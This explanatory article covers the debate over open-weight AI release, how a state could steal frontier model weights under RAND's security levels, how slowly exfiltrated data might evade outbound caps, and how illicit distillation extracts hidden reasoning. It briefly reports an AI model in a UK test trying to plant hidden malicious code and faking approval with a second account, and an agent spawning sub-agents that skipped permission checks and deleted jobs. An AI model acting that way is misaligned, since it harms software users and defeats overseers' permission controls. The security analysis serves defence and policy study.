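# State theft of AI model weights and the case for and against restricting open-weight release

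## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Companies that train large AI models can publish them for anyone to download, or keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether the most capable models should stay unpublished. Supporters of restriction point to cyberattacks, biological weapons, and rival governments, especially China's. A common reply, which addresses only the concern about governments, is that a state with a good intelligence service can steal an unpublished model or get something nearly as good, so withholding the model does little to stop it. Some people conclude that developers should publish their models. Others who share the worry about theft conclude that governments should guard a handful of the strongest models like military secrets.

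### Weights, copies and instances

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. They are stored in a file, which for the largest models runs to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would target this file in particular because it embodies all the expensive steps of making a model, from the computing power to the data and the research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. According to RAND, the thief would need only two more things to run the model. One is the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The other is inference compute, the computing power needed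 to run a trained model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Users reach the model through the developer's servers or a partner's, so the developer can monitor what they ask, refuse some requests and cut off accounts. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, so its developer has none of those controls. Attackers can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) and then share the altered model, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in a report. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). They trail the best closed models, though in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute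 put the gap in cyber capabilities at only four to seven months.

An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single weights file can supply as many instances as the hardware can run. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, imagines a data centre running millions of instances that work on separate tasks or divide up one project as colleagues would. A spy who copied the file would still need a data centre to run that many instances.

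A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can take down its download page, but copies already on other people's disks will keep working. Leaks are just as permanent. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and it pointed to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Wrongly publishing a model is therefore a harder mistake to fix than wrongly withholding one, which a company can correct by publishing later.

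### Where the argument comes from

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the argument its best-known form in July 2024, in a letter that accompanied the open-weight Llama 3.1 models. Siegler reprints the key passage in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*. Zuckerberg argues that closing American models will not keep them from China, because rival states have skilled spies and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He adds that most technology firms do little to make it harder. Slashdot (2024) summarized this in its headline as "China Will Steal Tech Anyway". If every model is closed, Zuckerberg expects a few big companies and America's geopolitical adversaries to have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses go without.

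Zuckerberg also gave business reasons. In the same letter, he complained about the years Meta spent building its services under Apple's rules and said Meta must not get locked into a competitor's closed system again. He also argued that competition was so tight that releasing any one model would give away little. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). The company returned to open weights in August 2026 with a new model series and another essay (Fortune, 2026).

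By then much of the industry had come out in support of open-weight models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the release of Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, had prompted talk in the Trump administration of action against open models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by early August. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

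Most of the letter concerns competition and cost. On security, the signatories claim less than Zuckerberg does. They say closed models are not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They don't name a state in that passage or say how likely a breach is. Hardly anyone disputes that closed models can leak and that keeping them closed is therefore imperfect protection. Showing that it protects against no one worth worrying about would require a much stronger argument. The signatories also argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable capability. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

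### The premises

None of these documents sets the argument out in full. Put together from them and from the wider debate, it rests on three premises:

1. A capable state will get the model, or a good enough substitute, whether or not the developer publishes it.
2. A few instances in that state's hands carry much of the danger.
3. Withholding the model costs defenders more than it costs states.

A substitute here means any other model good enough for an actor's intended task, however the actor obtained it. The argument depends heavily on what counts as a substitute. For example, a model well below the frontier (the highest level of capability any model has reached) may be good enough for a state that wants to find flaws in a particular piece of software.

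**Capable states get it anyway.** Whether this is true depends heavily on which state and when. Zuckerberg was writing about states with resources on China's scale. North Korea has skilled hackers but, as Amodei notes, no significant AI industry, so it lacks some of the routes open to China. Even if a government does obtain a substitute, getting it eighteen months late is a real setback.

Confirmed thefts of weights by state agencies would be the best evidence for this premise. Audits would also help if they showed that developers' defences, which RAND grades from SL1 to SL5, were too weak to stop a state attack. Much of the public commentary is weaker evidence. In a March 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2024), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research nightly, but he presented this as his own assumption.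 *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on national security and advanced AI, calls the leading labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A penetrated company has not necessarily lost its weights, because an intruder who can read internal messages may still be unable to copy out terabytes of data.

Stealing the weights is also only one way for a rival to get a comparable model. A later RAND report argues that the know-how behind training is far harder to contain than the weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. If that is right, a rival could still build something similar even if the weights were perfectly secured. The models that rivals publish partly show how similar it would be and how soon they could build it, but they show only the minimum a government might have, since its best model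 may never be made public.

**The argument assumes that a few instances of a model are enough to be dangerous.** A state that steals the weights does not also gain the data centres needed to run many instances. If the danger grew in proportion to the number of instances, a state short of chips could do little with even the best stolen model, and controls on chips would matter more than whether weights are kept secret or released.

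The gravest scenarios in the literature do not obviously support the premise. Amodei imagines fifty million geniuses under one government's control, directing drone armies and reading a whole population's messages. This would take enormous computing power. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing a model that can automate AI research. China could then start its own runaway cycle of AI improving AI. That scenario begins with the theft of one file, but China would also need chips to run the research experiments.

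The premise is more plausible for findings that can be reused, such as an unknown software flaw or a way to break a cipher. Such a finding only has to be made once, and whoever has it can then use it many times without the model. So the relevant evidence is how many instances of the model each task needs, and for how long they must run, to produce a result that matters.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects in April 2026, Nathan Lambert guessed that running a model of eight trillion parameters would take on the order of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He was writing after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that it kept to selected partners. Lambert stressed that these were estimates, and used them to argue that far fewer people can run such a model than can download it. That is a fair objection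 to the idea that open release would give every teenager a superweapon. But a government could easily afford $10,000 a day, and a successful ransomware gang could pay it too. If a few instances really are enough to do serious harm, then the low cost makes public release more dangerous, and anyone who uses this premise to play down the risk of open release has to explain why only states would benefit from it.

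**Defenders lose more from restriction than states do.** Several authors assert versions of this. The letter's signatories want defensive capability spread across many teams. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that trying to shut out bad actors concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies and leaves the slower work of hardening computer systems short of resources. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in December 2026, argues that activists under authoritarian rule are the ones who go without.

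The premise that withholding the model hurts defenders more than states is easy to satisfy. If states get the model regardless, withholding it barely hurts them, so any loss to defenders is larger. It is harder to determine how much defenders lose. That depends on which defenders have access to the closed model, what the rest could do with a copy, and how quickly they could use its results to make repairs. A hospital with one overworked IT technician, for example, gains little from a copy of a model that takes a hundred specialist chips to run.

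### Publish, or guard better?

People who accept that states can steal models, and that a stolen model is dangerous, have drawn opposite conclusions. Zuckerberg argued for publishing models, while Aschenbrenner argued for locking down the labs, with data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, and attack drills run by the US National Security Agency. He even quotes Andreessen's post in support. *America's Superintelligence Project* also treats penetration of the labs as a reason to secure frontier research.

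Andreessen was mocking the case for closed development when he wrote that, if AI really is like the atomic bomb, "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". He did not want nationalisation, as Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*. Elon Musk agreed with him that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets. Within three months, Aschenbrenner was seriously recommending much of what Andreessen had suggested in mockery.

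The argument that weights should be published because states will steal them anyway holds only if no affordable security would stop a determined state. People who want the weights guarded better instead have to believe that present security fails but better security could work. Zuckerberg partly concedes that last point when he complains in his letter that most companies do little to make theft harder, which implies that they could do more. Aschenbrenner reports an estimate from one unnamed security expert that China, if it made getting the weights its top priority, would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds down to single digits. If that estimate is anywhere near correct, whether states "will have it anyway" depends on how much protection companies and governments choose to pay for.

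Guarding weights does not stop a rival from training a comparable model or from using distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Still, guarding and open release conflict only over the strongest models. A government could put a few of those behind military-grade security and let developers publish everything weaker. Once a model is public, though, RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies.

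### Amodei's two concerns

On 27 July 2026, Amodei explained in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* why he disagreed with parts of the industry letter dated three days earlier. He distinguished two dangers that the debate tends to treat as one.

His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or for deep repression at home. He calls it "irrelevant" to this danger whether the models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

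His secondary concern is that anyone could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves could behave harmfully. He thinks open weights may well raise these risks because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can easily monitor use, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and instead proposed chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing.

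When Amodei says "irrelevant", he is talking about models that authoritarian states build for themselves, so the remark does not quite support Zuckerberg. It does not settle whether an American company should release its best model to the world, including those states. Amodei is also worried about being overtaken, whereas a rival that steals or downloads a model can at best draw level. Aschenbrenner would answer that drawing level may be enough, because he thinks China might build more data centres than the United States and could then win the race with equal models.

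Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as an example. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to organise even in the best case. Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, as he acknowledged in his January essay. So the same model could favour attackers in some uses and defenders in others.

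Everyone in this exchange has a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Anthropic's critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of presenting a business interest as a safety concern.

### Everyone else

The argument that states will have the weights anyway, so developers may as well publish them, leaves out everyone who is not a state. If every capable government had each new model on the day its developer finished it, publication would give those governments nothing. But it could still give the model to a ransomware gang or an extremist with a biology degree, neither of which has an intelligence service to steal it.

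*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to something comparable, so the effect has to be worked out group by group. The paper distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue a withheld model by several routes, from opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is cheap and easy to get, and from the many scattered defenders. How much release adds for a group by a given date depends on how useful the model is to that group and how likely the group is to lack a substitute at that date if the developer withholds the model. Release therefore adds nothing for a state that is sure to have a substitute, but nearly the model's full usefulness for opportunistic attackers with no other route.

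The same reasoning also supports the case for openness, because defenders without a substitute gain a great deal from release too. Commey cautions that this does not make release the better policy, since heavy misuse by small attackers or irreversible losses can outweigh the defenders' gain.

This argument is often confused with the claim that banning open-weight models is futile because bad actors would simply download them. An August 2026 Tech Policy Press article quotes the reporter Tony Peng to this effect and compares his point to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The claim has force against a ban on a model that is already on thousands of hard drives, but it doesn't apply when a developer has yet to decide whether to release a model, because there is nothing to download before publication.

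Filling in the missing step would require estimating how long each group would take to find an adequate substitute, and counting the people whom public access would newly equip. Commey adds that default safeguards need to be measured for both the misuse they deter and the legitimate work they obstruct. A state can remove these safeguards from a downloaded model, but a careless or unskilled attacker may not bother.

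## Can a government steal the weights of a closed model?

A government with first-rate intelligence services could probably steal the weights of a closed model if it made the theft a priority. Outside assessors, former US security officials and Anthropic itself agree that leading developers could not reliably stop such an attack today. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has carried one out. An intruder in a developer's network still has to reach the weights and transfer a very large file out before anyone stops it.

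### Attackers and security levels

Most assessments of weight security use the framework from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. The framework groups 38 "attack vectors", or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, into nine categories.

About half of these categories are ordinary hacking. An attacker can exploit software flaws, steal or guess passwords, or break the system that controls access. An attacker can also bypass that system, for instance by finding another copy of the weights on a less protected machine. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The rest involve eavesdropping, reaching machines that have no internet connection, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing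 staff. The most extreme methods are armed break-ins and military takeover. According to RAND, attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against organisations, though not necessarily AI companies.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic defences. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state-backed groups. A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to guard against those eight, so it can be well run by commercial standards and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

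RAND defines one security level for each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
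| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, often the same states, but they differ in how much effort the state puts into one target. RAND describes SL4 as protection against operations that the top institutions can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 as protection against the handful they care about most. Whether China could steal the weights from a developer at SL4 would therefore depend on how highly China prioritized that model. Even for SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

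RAND's ratings describe a single operation, but a state can carry out many. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. If each attempt on a developer had a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would work would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 2 per cent, the total would fall to about 18 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a developer that catches one intruder can close the hole others would have used, and an intruder nobody catches can learn the system and come back. Still, a state that keeps trying may get through defences that stop most attacks.

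Excelling at only one kind of defence also doesn't help much. A developer with superb software security can still employ someone who takes a bribe. According to RAND, extra spending on any one of its categories does not make up for a gap in another.

### How hard is it to move the file?

Weights take up a lot of space, which helps the defender. The size of the file in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. For a model of 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each:

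2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Storing the same model at 16 bits per weight would take 5.6 terabytes. Developers often round weights to fewer bits, losing some quality to save memory, so a thief may find a smaller version already made.

Mark Zuckerberg's remark that models "fit on a thumb drive" is about right in terms of storage. The largest Llama 3.1 model he was releasing had 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive sold in shops. The 1.4-terabyte model would need a two-terabyte drive. A model with eight trillion parameters, Nathan Lambert's guess for Mythos, would take up 8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which is too much for a thumb drive but fits on a few portable disks.

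The remark leaves out the difficulty of getting the file onto the drive. A thief needs a machine that can read the whole file, has a working port and will write to an unknown device. At SL3, a developer lets staff use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and its guards sweep the data centre for unauthorised devices. Copying 1.4 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second would also take almost four hours.

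The same arithmetic applies to theft over the network, where the developer can control the transfer speed. The transfer takes about 16 days at 1 megabyte a second, but it would take more than four years at 10 kilobytes a second, and by then the model would have little value.

Developers can limit outbound data without disrupting their service because the text a chatbot sends its users is tiny compared with the model's weights. A token, the fragment of a word that models process, is about four bytes of English text, so a data centre producing a million tokens a second would send out only about 4 megabytes a second, ignoring images, video and the extra data sent with each message. A thief who used a quarter of that capacity would need 16 days to get the 1.4-terabyte model out, and in that time someone might notice that customers were getting less text than the network was sending. In May 2025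 Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, among other protections, but it designed these measures to stop attackers other than states.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both positions are understandable, because limits cause little trouble on a server that only answers customers, but researchers and engineers need to move weights between machines and data centres, and every exception made for them is a route that a thief might use. Sixteen days is also not long for a state. According to RAND, most state-level intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, so a slow leak could finish long before anyone starts looking for it. The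 limit gives the developer time to catch the thief, but this helps only if the developer is watching for theft during that time.

A data cap sized to stop the theft of terabytes also doesn't protect smaller secrets. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. An engineer could also memorize a training method, a software flaw that the model has found, or a way to break a cipher.

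### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses the same wording, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

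Faisal also quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the labs' spending on security did not match what they said about the dangers of their models, and that they could do much more.

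Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact grade, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 is invisible from outside, such as how many employees can reach the weights and what the software lets those employees do with them. An outside assessor could miss good defences that a company keeps quiet about, or holes that can only be found by testing from inside. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a grade on its scale is an expert judgement.

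This disagreement hardly matters for theft by a state, though, because a company that fully met SL3 would still not have defences designed for state attackers, and Anthropic does not claim to have them. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company aims its current protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who string together several zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these two groups.

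The appendix lists ten protections, including the outbound limits and two-person approval, a list of the only programs allowed to run on certain machines, physical security keys, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. In the public version, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the protections work.

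Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. And as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

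There is already some evidence for the second of these. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add hidden malicious code to a publicly shared software project, using a second account to fake approval for the change. It picked the wrong target, but tampering with software that others depend on is one of RAND's nine categories of attack, and the model attempted it without a human directing each step.

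Small teams can also get far with the models already on sale. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Breaking into a company is not the same as reaching its weights, but an intelligence agency has far more resources than three people with a commercial chatbot.

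Earlier assessments also found security weak. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that some top labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 to SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These ratings are impressions on a shared scale, not independent measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, none of them puts a leading developer at SL4, and the companies, which are best placed to correct them, have not done so.

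### Has it happened?

As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading closed model's weights. The reports published in 2026 describe weak defences, break-ins and misuse of access, but none confirms that a state stole weights.

The two leaks that RAND counts happened after the developer had shared the weights outside the company, not through break-ins. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. These leaks are good evidence that sharing weights with partners is risky, but they are little evidence of whether a spy could get into a data centre that the developer controls.

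The Linwei Ding case is closer to espionage. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over roughly a year, he had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers to a personal cloud account, while secretly working with technology companies in China. A conviction for economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Google is one of the world's most security-conscious companies, and an insider still took valuable AI secrets from it, but documents are far smaller than weights and many more employees need to read them.

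Intruders have also got into AI companies without any reported theft of weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Nobody took weights or breached the company's core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

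Perhaps no state has stolen a frontier model, which would not be surprising. Until recently, a model may not have been worth one of a state's few top-priority operations, especially when free models were only months behind and the thief would need many chips to make full use of a stolen one. Anthropic argues that theft becomes more attractive as other routes close, which implies that it was less attractive while they were open.

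A state may already have stolen a closed model's weights without anyone noticing or disclosing it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret so that the developer wouldn't fix the vulnerability before its next model was ready. The developer would also have reason to keep quiet, since disclosure could worry investors and customers. The public learned about the 2023 OpenAI breach from the press, more than a year later.

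It helps to put rough numbers on this. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that 80 per cent of such thefts would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate only slightly:

0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26 per cent.

Criminals and hobbyists are different because many of them would sell the weights, demand a ransom or post them online. If only 20 per cent of their thefts would stay secret, the same starting estimate falls to about 8 per cent. The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results does not depend on their exact values. The lack of known cases is decent evidence that criminals have not been stealing frontier models, but very weak evidence that states have not.

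Whether a developer would notice a theft depends partly on how closely it watches its own systems, and Anthropic's report gives reasons to doubt that it would. In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's automated monitoring covered none of this, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. Someone copying a file would not have left such a visible sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines. The incident involved no theft, and network alarms might catch a large transfer that this monitoring would miss. But a developer with such gaps can't treat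 the absence of alarms as proof that nothing was stolen.

The evidence supports the claim that a capable state could probably steal a frontier model if it tried hard. It does not establish that any state has done so, and nothing in the public record has confirmed Marc Andreessen's assumption that China downloads American labs' research every night.

### Can better security keep a state out?

RAND's highest security level gives some idea of what it would take to prevent such a theft. The weights would stay on a network isolated from the outside world except when the model is serving users. Even people with approved access could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. Guards would inspect devices, everyone who entered would be supervised, and most forms of communication would be disabled in hardware. The developer would write its own software and build its own equipment, or buy only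 from extremely reliable suppliers. Its staff would look for unknown flaws in their systems before attackers found them. Executives and others who handle sensitive material would get personal protection. A thief would have to get through eight independent layers of defence.

Many of these measures get in the way of research. Researchers improve a model by running it, altering it and comparing versions, which goes faster when many people have easy access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Software that let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it would ease the conflict. Even then, if a serious fault took down an SL5 system, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the cause,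 and customers would have to wait.

A developer in a race has a reason to resist security restrictions. If they slowed its research by 10 per cent, it would lose more than a month of progress every year to competitors who skipped them. If a foreign state stole the model, much of the harm would fall on other people. This is why people so often discuss making security mandatory.

Money alone wouldn't get a developer to SL5 quickly. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Several of the required measures did not exist as products. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that the work could take five years of research and massive investment. Anthropic plans what it calls "moonshot" security research, aimed at unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers.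 *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August risk report by the blogger thezvi, judges the company's progress on this and related goals to be marginal.

Serving customers is the hardest part of protecting the weights. A model with hundreds of millions of users has to run in many data centres that take requests from the internet and send answers back, while one used by only a few dozen government researchers can stay in a sealed building. RAND thought that developers would need new, specialised hardware to serve a model to the public at SL5, similar to the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to protect encryption keys. Its experts agreed strongly on one nearer step, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. In mid-2024, RAND did not consider the technology ready for production use. The proposal to guard a handful of the strongest models like military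 secrets is therefore much easier to carry out if those models are not also commercial products.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top security levels. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. At the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A good deal of history supports the pessimists. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, despite their heavy spending on security. On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to break into several US government agencies. The affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).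 If those agencies cannot keep China out, an AI company may also struggle to do so.

States also have advantages that are easy to underestimate. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. An intelligence agency can spread the cost of its tools over many operations, so a software flaw that costs half a million dollars to find may cost almost nothing to reuse. It can also place its own people in jobs at the target company or threaten an employee's relatives. A developer is in an even worse position if the government of the country where it is based wants the weights, since that government can send in officials.

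But the history of breaches mostly records successes, because failed attacks rarely make the news. It also groups break-ins to networks that an agency uses with thefts of its best-protected secrets, which are very different achievements. And the argument for publishing models holds only if a state would get each new model about as soon, and about as surely, as if the developer had put it online.

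That is doubtful even for China, and more so for countries with fewer resources. North Korea reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, which is plenty to threaten a company at SL3 but much less than the largest powers can spend. A developer that reached SL4 might keep out most states most of the time and force the strongest to use one of their few top-priority operations. One operation might not be enough, because stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Unless the state kept its access undetected, it would have to break in again for each new model, against defences the developer had kept improving.

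## How else can a government get a comparable model?

A government that can't steal a model's weights, or doesn't want to devote a top-priority operation to stealing them, has other options. It can benefit when a domestic company imitates the model through distillation. It can also use the model through a middleman, steal the know-how behind it, pay for a model to be trained at home, or use what domestic companies already offer. China can do all of these. A country without an AI industry mostly has to buy access or download models that others publish.

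### How distillation works

In distillation, a lab sends a large number of prompts to one model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to reproduce them. Anthropic notes that developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Illicit distillation uses the same method on a competitor's model, covertly and usually through fake accounts.

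A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. To train the student on a saved prompt x and the teacher's answer y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the lab adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The loss would reach zero only if the student were certain to write exactly what the teacher wrote.

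The student only approximates the teacher, partly because the lab has the teacher's answers but not the calculations behind them. A developer distilling its own model can use the probability that the teacher gave every possible token at each step, but an outside customer normally gets only the token that the teacher picked. If the teacher gave one token a 70 per cent chance, the customer would have to ask the same question about 100 times to estimate that figure to within roughly five percentage points. The answers also cover only the prompts that the lab sent, and the student's architecture and earlier training may be too weak for it to reproduce what a stronger model does.

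Small imperfections matter more on long tasks. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the student 98 per cent, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a short question, but on a task of 100 steps the teacher would succeed 0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent of the time and the student only 0.98^100 ≈ 13 per cent. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the gap is usually smaller, but a student that matches its teacher on short tests may still do much worse on a long task such as breaking into a network.

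Labs especially want the teacher's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of this reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for exposing the full reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the lab then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

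Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and long tasks that use software tools, with fewer exchanges than these labs had collected. The gains can extend to biology and hacking even if the exchanges contain almost nothing about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new one, which would suit a government that wants a model that never refuses.

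### The 2026 campaigns

In its first disclosure, in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

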